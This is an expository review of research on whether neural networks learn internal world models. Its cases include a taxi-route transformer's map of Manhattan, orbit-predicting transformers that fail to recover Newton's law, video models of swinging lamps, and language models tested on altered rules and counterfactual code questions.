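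An internal map must also represent how streets connect intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and measured which of the 4,516 directions grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, probes predicted the intersection that each legal turn would lead to. They were correct 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

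To reach its destination, the network needs both a map and the direction of the goal, which its activations encode with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers rotated this encoded direction, the taxi followed it. When they removed it, the taxi reached its goal on only 23% of the longest journeys, down from 94%. More than 99% of its turns were still legal, so a test that checked only for legal turns would have missed the damage.

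### How a good map produces impossible streets

The 4,516 intersection directions overlap because most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. On average, each direction is about 48 degrees from the nearest other direction, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about 67% strength on another. If the true position has a strength of 500, the other registers about 335. That margin of 165 is well above the random activity in the position code, which is typically around 50. If the true signal drops to 170, the margin is only about 56, and noise can make the wrong intersection the strongest.

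Many of these confusions are harmless. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, so the next turn is often legal even when the encoded position is wrong. Vafa and others had criticised this kind of grouping in a later test, the inductive bias probe. The network also carries forward its recent positions, which often lets it recover within a few turns.

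The randomly chosen test rides were more likely to confuse the network. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. In the test, 5.4% of positions came after at least 60 turns with 20 or more still to go, compared with only 0.1% in training-style rides. The signal for the true position became much weaker at those positions, which accounted for 57% of the failures in which the ride left the road. Even so, the network took an illegal turn on only 8.5% of the randomly chosen rides.

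Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by cause and tried to repair each kind. The last column gives the best result among the edits they compared.

| Failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens in the activations | Cut in the probability of an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | An overlapping intersection with different exits becomes strongest | 80%, by clearing noise |
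| Silent slip | 24% | The right intersection is strongest, but others still influence the turn | 90%, by clearing noise |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection wins | 75%, by restoring the signal |
| Giving up | 16% | A signal to stop appears, along with unusually strong noise | 74%, by clearing noise |

These slips may also explain why the reconstructed map looked so strange. In the control, a ride with a wrong label otherwise followed a real route, so the algorithm could repair it by adding a short false street. A network that has confused two intersections may then make turns that suit the wrong one, and the algorithm would have to draw a street to somewhere farther away.

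The compression scores have a similar explanation. For this network, the test largely measured how hard the rest of the ride was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the correct intersection could be read from the activations after both routes. They then kept a set of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the furthest, although the starting position could still be read in 99.8% of cases. With distant destinations, 30 continuations contained about 2,500 turns in total, and one improbable turn was enough to fail the test.

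As a final check, the researchers added the correct position to the activations after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success on the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. (The starting figure is higher than Vafa and colleagues' 51% because Beckmann and colleagues ran the test again.)

These repairs are diagnostic, because they depend on someone outside the network who knows where the taxi is. They show that the network gets better answers from its map when it has a clear position to look up. Even with the repairs, 28% of detour rides failed, so the network is still not a reliable driver.

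### Has the network recovered the map?

Vafa and colleagues say that a network has recovered a world if it accepts exactly the sequences that the world allows. By that definition, the random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan, whatever is found in its activations. Beckmann and colleagues test whether the network contains and uses a faithful map, and for most intersections it does. The two results are compatible, but the second means that we cannot infer from strange routes that the network's internal map is incoherent. Their result also fits the definition of understanding used here better, because the network works out turns for new journeys from an internal model, though unreliably on long rides.

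The reanalysis mostly confirms Vafa and colleagues' verdict on the other two taxi networks. The position could be read with 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the second. Those figures depend on how the position is read. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for averaged directions. Yet moving the taxi worked in only 20.5% of cases with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averaged ones. Since the more accurate probe gave less control over the network, a high probe score is poor evidence that this network uses a map. Vafa and colleagues were right that a network can make near-perfect turns and yield a successful probe while having a very poor map.

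Training seems to matter more than size. Smaller networks trained for longer on the same random walks had equally readable positions and made mistakes less often, and one of them passed 77.5% of detour tests without any repair. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. This makes the activations for different histories that lead to the same future more similar, as the compression test requires. It can also teach false connections. In a toy world with only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained the network's predictions to match its own later activations, and they report better legality and robustness on the Manhattan rides.

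Manhattan is an easy place to look for an internal model because it has a finite number of positions, each turn has one result, and the researchers had the true map to search for. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's position and its compass, but they didn't close a street to see whether the network would find another route. Their detailed account of the failures comes from a single trained network, and they leave open what more complicated worlds would require.

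General language models are harder to assess. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further clue possible after one set and impossible after the other. In 2024 this looked like evidence that GPT-4 had no coherent model of the seats. After the taxi reanalysis, it could also be explained by GPT-4 having a model and using it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues cite work by Lepori and colleagues (2026) in which language models formed representations from material in the prompt but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

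## Can a network predict almost perfectly without finding the law?

The taxi network had thousands of separate streets to learn. Planetary motion should need much less, because one short law covers every solar system. By Newton's law of gravitation, a star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m with a force

F = GMm/r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law can predict orbits, but they can also work out the force on a planet. A network trained only to predict orbits may not be able to do that.

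### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and the network received only their positions at regular intervals. On solar systems absent from the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999).

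That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets don't move far between observations. Based on the errors Vafa and colleagues report, a program that repeated each planet's last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around the orbit's average. But the network had certainly learned how orbits continue, since its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's for the next step and about 1,000 times smaller for 100 steps ahead.

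### How the inductive bias probe works

Good predictions don't reveal whether a network works with masses and distances or with something else, so Vafa and colleagues gave the network new tasks. Their inductive bias probe tests what kind of rule a network adopts when a few examples fit more than one. The probe is easiest to follow in a much smaller world they also studied, a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. The network sees only lists of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2.

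1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 lists of moves, and label each one according to the position it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, then have it label new lists.
4. Start again with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The labels are arbitrary, so the scores measure patterns across the copies. If the network generalises from positions, two lists that lead to the same position should get matching labels in every copy, which is what the first score measures. The second measures whether lists that lead to different positions get labels that vary independently. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

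The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. These are continuous quantities, so for orbits the researchers used weighted sums of them as labels. They compared the fine-tuned networks with a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Forces from a network that can predict orbits

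Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A program that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points did well, but it had access to the true state.

Not knowing the planets' masses doesn't explain the network's failure to find the law. A planet's path does reveal almost nothing about its mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor. But this test used forces scaled so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. The network needed only the direction of the star and the square of the distance.

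They next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using data from thousands of solar systems, including two labelled points from each test system. Then they ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predictions |
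|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't even mention distance. The program with access to the true state yielded the correct law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. The five formulas therefore seem to be better evidence that no short formula fits the predictions than that the network has five laws. A further experiment used pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move and their motion carries information about the masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

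The researchers also tried three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these, so they put a planet's 450 positions and the force at ten of them in the prompt, and asked for the missing values. The prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could have worked out the missing values with a calculator. In the published example, the value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 26.99 units from the star. The planet ends up 25.62 units away, where the law gives a value of about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

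Most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. Still, all three had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so such training is evidently not enough for a model to recognise when a law applies.

### Networks that group positions by their legal moves

On the line of five positions and in Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design. The scores for the transformer were:

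| Domain | Training on moves | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | No | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | No | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained transformer's top-ranked move was legal every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Yet training on Othello made it worse at telling boards apart in the probe. The best network on the line was an LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each move. It scored 0.78 and 0.92.

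Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, so a network doesn't need to distinguish them to make a legal next move. Different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. All five network designs showed this kind of gap in both domains. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

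This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that an Othello network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. But a network may do so and still not use the board when it learns something new from 100 examples. The probe may also be unusually demanding, because the networks have to learn random labels for boards, which is a less natural task than judging which player has more discs. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge that instead, the transformer with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. So the earlier training had taught it something useful about the board, even though its score for telling boards apart had fallen. Still, across the five designs, those with better probe scores tended to do better on more natural questions like this one.

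### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning alters the activations it is supposed to test. They kept the networks' parameters fixed and trained linear probes to read physical quantities from the activations. They then tested the probes on simulations with settings, such as the mass of the central star, outside the training range. When a network predicted well, the probes could recover quantities such as the inverse-square force, with correlations above 0.90 in some tests. Methods that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

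Internò and colleagues also repeated the orbit experiment. They found that fine-tuning made the network discard features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. If they are right, the original network contained more information about the physics than its force predictions suggested.

Fine-tuning isn't always this destructive. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the correlation between predicted and true energy was 0.83 with a linear probe and 0.81 with full fine-tuning. In a simulated supernova, fine-tuning was misleading in the opposite direction, because it produced good accuracy from a network that had failed to learn the dynamics.

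A linear probe can show that distance is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The inductive bias probe shows what ordinary fine-tuning builds on, and a network that discards information about distance while learning about forces isn't building on Newton's law. But a low score on the inductive bias probe doesn't show that the network learned no physics in its first round of training.

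### Kepler's method or Newton's?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Training starts with a random embedding for every token, so interval 3,500 is at first no more similar to 3,501 than to 12. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are neighbours.

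The network learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in its embeddings that best matched each coordinate and found an R² of about 0.86. On this map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network's predictions were much more precise than the map. It must have held finer information in some other form, and Liu and colleagues allow that the map could be nonlinear.

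In a simpler task, with points moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network that takes in coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues think this was because the network has to use its own predictions as input to predict a long stretch of orbit, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every dataset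 size they tried.

Given up to 100 past positions, the improved network still didn't predict orbits the way Newton would have. Probes could read the length and width of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for forces was only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues infer that the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When the network was given only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for forces and 0.9 for the ellipse.

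Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the star. In that term, a is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions almost has to compute something like a.

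This worked partly because every star in these simulations had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. The stars in the original experiment varied tenfold in mass, so the network would have needed at least three positions, instead of two, to predict how sharply a planet's path was about to bend.

### Is prediction the wrong goal?

The tokens were a fault of the set-up, and Liu and colleagues showed how to avoid it. Their other result counts against prediction as a way of finding laws. Networks given many positions predicted orbits more accurately than those given two, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing the network with the smallest error would therefore have chosen the Kepler-like one. The networks learned forces only when the researchers withheld positions that would have improved the predictions.

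Newton's law had no advantage over Kepler's laws on the original training data either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and computed the paths from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse that a network could predict without error using Kepler's laws alone.

Sometimes the data can't distinguish the right law from a wrong one, even in principle. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In units where both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, a planet that starts at that distance with a speed of 1, moving at right angles to the pull, follows the same circle at the same speed under either law. No recording of that orbit, however long or exact, could show which law produced it.

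An experiment would quickly show which law holds. Released from rest at a distance of 2, the planet would accelerate inwards at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. For a broad class of candidate laws, Yuan and Liu prove that a learner can recover the true law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for every pair of candidates, some available experiment can tell the two apart.

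So a network trained to predict can find a law if its training data include situations in which rival rules give different results, and if it can represent the law easily. Developers can also build in part of the answer. Freeborn tried both approaches on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One network fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured the planet's cycles but contained no ellipse. A second system had Kepler's geometry built in and only had to learn the numbers. It found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn accepts that the second system owed much of its success to its designer.

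Predicting what happens under a changed law is harder still. Wang and Priye (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, warn that a learned model may keep applying the law it saw in training. They built general constraints on energy into their models and let the models learn the details of each system. One such model predicted the effect of an intervention absent from its training 2 to 17 times better than a simpler linear model, but only when the researchers specified how the intervention corresponded to the model's parameters. Without that information, its errors were at least seven times larger than on familiar cases.

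### Laws of motion in video models

The same question applies to video generators, which developers train to produce realistic images in the hope that they also learn physics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained generators on videos of simulated objects that moved and collided. The generators did very well on motion within the range of their training videos but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the nearest training example. They matched examples by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. This is close to recall as defined here, although the resulting video is new.

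*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports more success with newer models. It studies lamps that swing because their support moves. The training includes no penalty for breaking a physical law. The video model Wan learned a nonlinear law of motion, in the sense that its lamps obeyed the law in cases absent from training. The nonlinear terms accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. Wan trained only on computer-rendered lamps, but it could also make a lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion.

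The same work found that a model can learn the law and still fail to make a lamp swing from a single frame. This failure doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the law, because a single frame shows where the lamp is but not how fast it is moving, and the paper treats inferring the current state as a separate ability from following the law. The paper also judges whether a model has learned a law only by its behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether Wan has a compact internal model.

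Realistic appearance is a poor guide to any of this. One measure of appearance ranked another model, Hunyuan, above Wan, even though Wan's lamps followed more accurate paths. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem, in which every generated path looks plausible but a quantity such as energy has the wrong distribution across all of them. Small errors can cause this even if they average to zero. For example, kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so random errors of 10% in speed raise the average kinetic energy by 1%.

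### Locally reliable fragments

Freeborn discusses one account of what a network learns when it predicts well without finding the law, the "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" from a 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues. They argue that ordinary training can split a network's abilities into disconnected, redundant fragments, which then become entangled with one another. The network's outputs can still be excellent, but problems appear when someone tries to change one ability without disturbing others, or to use the network under new conditions.

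Freeborn's own fractured understanding hypothesis is that the understanding is real but tends to consist of many rules that each work locally, instead of a few that work everywhere. He gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its training data with a great many different patchworks of local rules. Training improves a network in small steps, so it's likely to reach a patchwork before a general rule. And once the errors are small, there is little pressure to reorganise. The network that learned modular addition did replace its stored answers with one rule, but weight decay supplied the pressure, and a simple rule existed for it to find.

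Both hypotheses fit the orbit transformer, whose errors were tiny long before it needed to use forces. Kumar and colleagues argue that good outputs can hide a disordered internal structure that will cause trouble later. But Freeborn would count reliable predictions for new solar systems as some understanding of orbits, though not of forces, if they come from an internal model. He points out that people's understanding is often patchy too. Someone who is good at catching a ball has a working grasp of how it flies, but would probably miss it on the Moon.

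Almost any mixture of success and failure seems to fit Freeborn's hypothesis. It would be more informative if it predicted where a network's understanding will fail. Vafa and colleagues showed that such predictions are possible when they proposed that networks would confuse Othello boards with the same legal moves, and then found that the networks did.

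## Do language models follow altered premises or repeat the usual case?

If someone changes one rule of a familiar task, a language model that relies on recall should also tend to give the answer that was right under the usual rule. For example, to add 27 + 62 in base 9, you carry at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, which gives another 0 and a carry of 1, so the answer is 100. A model that keeps to the usual rule will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

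A question tests whether a model follows the changed rule only if the original and changed rules give different answers. Many addition problems have the same answer under both. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both base 10 and base 9, since neither column reaches nine.

### The same task under two sets of rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models 11 tasks, each in a usual version and at least one altered version that required the same kind of reasoning. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both. The altered rules were less common than the usual ones but not meant to be unheard of. In one task, the models had to work out what a program would do in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a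 chess game, and the models had to judge whether the first four moves were legal.

A low score could simply mean that a model hadn't taken in the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one (after 28 comes 30). These are GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

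| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check on altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running a program, lists numbered from 0 or 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Legality of chess openings, usual or swapped pieces | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects by compass, usual or turned by 90° | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Logic, premises that fit or defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

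Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4 did little better than that, even though it always identified the positions of the knights and bishops correctly.

The models made fewer errors on cases that are common in text. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. On the logic task, all four models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world. They also did better when a conclusion that followed from the premises was itself true.

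But GPT-4 did more than recite. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Questions that were harder under the usual rule also tended to be harder under the altered one, as they would be if GPT-4 used some of the same procedure for both. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Wu and colleagues also admit that the usual and altered versions of a task may not be equally hard. For instance, a musician looking for the fifth note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the usual key and then take the extra step of shifting it. They expect that people could adapt to the altered rules given enough time, but offer this as a hypothesis.

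These results describe models from early 2023. By 2025, some models could follow at least one kind of stated change almost perfectly, according to a study designed to test something harder.

### Hiding the cause inside a program

A base-9 question states everything the model needs, so in Pearl's terms it is about an intervention. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests described as counterfactual are also about interventions. A true counterfactual question also requires abduction, such as the inference about one plant's soil in the gardener's example.

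Vashishtha and colleagues make abduction unavoidable by hiding a variable in a computer program. One of their functions takes an input x, which the model sees, and a whole number r from 2 to 8, which it doesn't:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
- Otherwise, return r − x.

Suppose the function received x = 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned if x had been 20? Since r − 10 = −4, r must be 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. Someone who didn't work out r would have seven possible answers, from 22 to 160. The matched interventional version keeps the same function and question but reveals r, so the model only has to run the function again with the new x.

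Some functions return only a remainder after division, so several values of r fit what happened. The model must then list every output that could have resulted.

Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, a caterer charges $68 a tray, takes 14% off that charge, and adds an unstated service fee for each tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find the cost of 11. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven discounted trays come to $643.28, and adding $5.50 in fees gives $648.78. But the whole bill is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the same answer without working out the fee. This shortcut fails on the problems where the hidden fee is a flat amount.

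GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the word problems when the problems stated the hidden quantity and 68.6% when they didn't. The reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were nearly perfect on the interventional code questions. The next table gives the share of counterfactual code questions for which each model found exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Short if-else | Long if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
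|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17% | 30% | 35% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 69% | 78% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after imitation | 59% | 42% | 23% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 68% | 58% | 36% | 8% |

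Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini score less than half on the counterfactual versions, but o4-mini does so only on the functions with three hidden numbers.

### Which training narrowed the gap

The last two rows of the table come from Vashishtha and colleagues, who tried to teach small Qwen models the missing skill by training them only on short if-else functions. One group learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward each time a model's final answer was exactly right.

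Imitation and reinforcement learning both worked well on the kind of function used in training. Imitation helped less with three hidden numbers, left the 7-billion-parameter model no better at while loops, and didn't carry over to word problems. Reinforcement learning improved the models on every kind of problem, including word problems, although they had practised only on code. It narrowed the gap, but the 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 8% of the while-loop questions correctly, whereas ordinary models could score above 70% on the interventional versions.

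The narrow range of practice problems may explain part of the small models' failure, and imitation itself may not be the cause. The stronger model they copied, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had also learned by imitating another model's reasoning, but on much more varied problems, and it scored 63% on while loops.

It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from abduction. A counterfactual question takes more work than the matching interventional one, because the model has to run the function backwards, find every r that fits, and run it forwards again for each one. Vashishtha and colleagues tried to separate these factors by having o4-mini grade the models' plans and calculations. Larger Qwen models calculated better but didn't plan better. The models trained with reinforcement learning had the best plans, and many of their remaining errors were in calculation. However, plans lost marks for trying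 values of r one at a time. With only seven possible values, trying them all and keeping those that return −4 is a valid way to infer r.

### Small networks that reuse the noise

Transformers can learn counterfactual inference from scratch if their training requires it. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small transformers on lists of number pairs that follow y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same throughout a list and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The model must then predict what y would have been for one pair, indicated in the prompt, if its x had been different.

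Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. The slope accounts for 6, so u is 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that had learned the slope but ignored the noise would say 10. In general, where x′ is the new value,

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

The network therefore has to estimate β from the whole list and copy the right pair from it.

Networks of four designs learned the task. The transformer made the smallest errors and needed the fewest pairs. Without its attention layers, which let it draw on earlier parts of the prompt, more pairs didn't help. Versions with only attention layers learned the task, but less accurately. Spreading the same eight attention units over more layers reduced the error. Training on more varied lists also reduced it, even when the test lists came from a different distribution.

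The formula for the counterfactual answer y′ doesn't contain the noise u, so a network can get the right answer without representing u separately. Miller and colleagues prove that a counterfactual answer can be computed directly from the observed values whenever x and y together determine u. Small errors alone don't show whether a network computes the answer directly or works out u first.

Every training list also had the same causal structure and ended with the correct counterfactual answer, which ordinary text seldom supplies. The networks could therefore learn the form of the equation from their training, unlike the doctors in Anna's case. The experiment shows that a transformer can make the inference, but not that training on text produces this ability.

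### Making a change and undoing it

Questions with altered premises normally need an answer key, and writing one for every possible change would be impractical. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need one, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match. For example, if the model answers that six pencils at $2 each cost $12 and that eight would cost $16, it should answer $12 again when it changes the number back to six.

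The check tests only stated changes and doesn't require the model to infer a hidden cause. A model could also pass by ignoring both changes and repeating its first answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to make the two answers match if it is rewarded for this, and they saw it happen in a small model they deliberately trained for too long.

Lin and colleagues tried the check on six models with open parameters, most of them small. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were accurate more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models had memorised many of the problems. The gap may also reflect the difficulty of the procedure, because in some of the published failures the model undid its change incorrectly.

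Checking whether a model's first and third answers agree seems more useful for improving answers than for diagnosing understanding. Lin and colleagues had the models retry until the two answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy on GSM8K problems with an added condition. On altered programming problems, it improved the Llama models' results but worsened those of the other models.

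### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Another way to change a question is to keep the concept but change the task. A model may recall a definition, but it has to do some computation to decide whether a new poem fits that definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared performance on these two kinds of task. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme. The title refers to the story of Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

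Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A handful of well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely human misunderstanding. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models go wrong in the same ways as people.

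They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of it, produce new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed at about 28% of the classifications, 40% of the new examples and 40% of the edits. (The paper gives 55% for classification because it doubles that rate, so that pure guessing counts as 100%.)

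Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, so its errors can't all come from one consistent misunderstanding.

In a second, automated test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the grades did not match the expected grade. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But they also asked for some slightly incorrect answers, and a model that accidentally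 wrote a correct one and then graded it correctly would still count as having misunderstood.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. The objection is fair, because without human scores we can't tell how unusual a failure rate of 28% or 40% is. Many people can also recognise a bad rhyme without being able to find a good one, so GPT-4o's performance in the opening example may be closer to human performance than it looks. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry about difficulty only with examples of failures they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make.

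To address the worry that a definition alone is a weak test, they ran a further analysis that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on later questions. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly, a strict standard that a model that was right 90% of the time would meet in only about 35% of cases.

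### Habit, missing inference or misreading?

Misreading the instructions explains little of GPT-4's errors in base-9 addition. It passed the comprehension check 90% of the time. If it had also got each of the two columns right 90% of the time, it would have got about 81% of the sums right instead of 38.6%. Misreading matters more for the weaker models of 2023, some of which passed the check only about half the time.

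Sometimes the instructions are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues give the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number" and ask whether 6 is divisible by 2. It is if 6 still equals 2 × 3, but not if a prime still has no divisors except itself and 1. The question doesn't specify which parts of arithmetic should stay the same, so a model's "wrong" answer may be reasonable.

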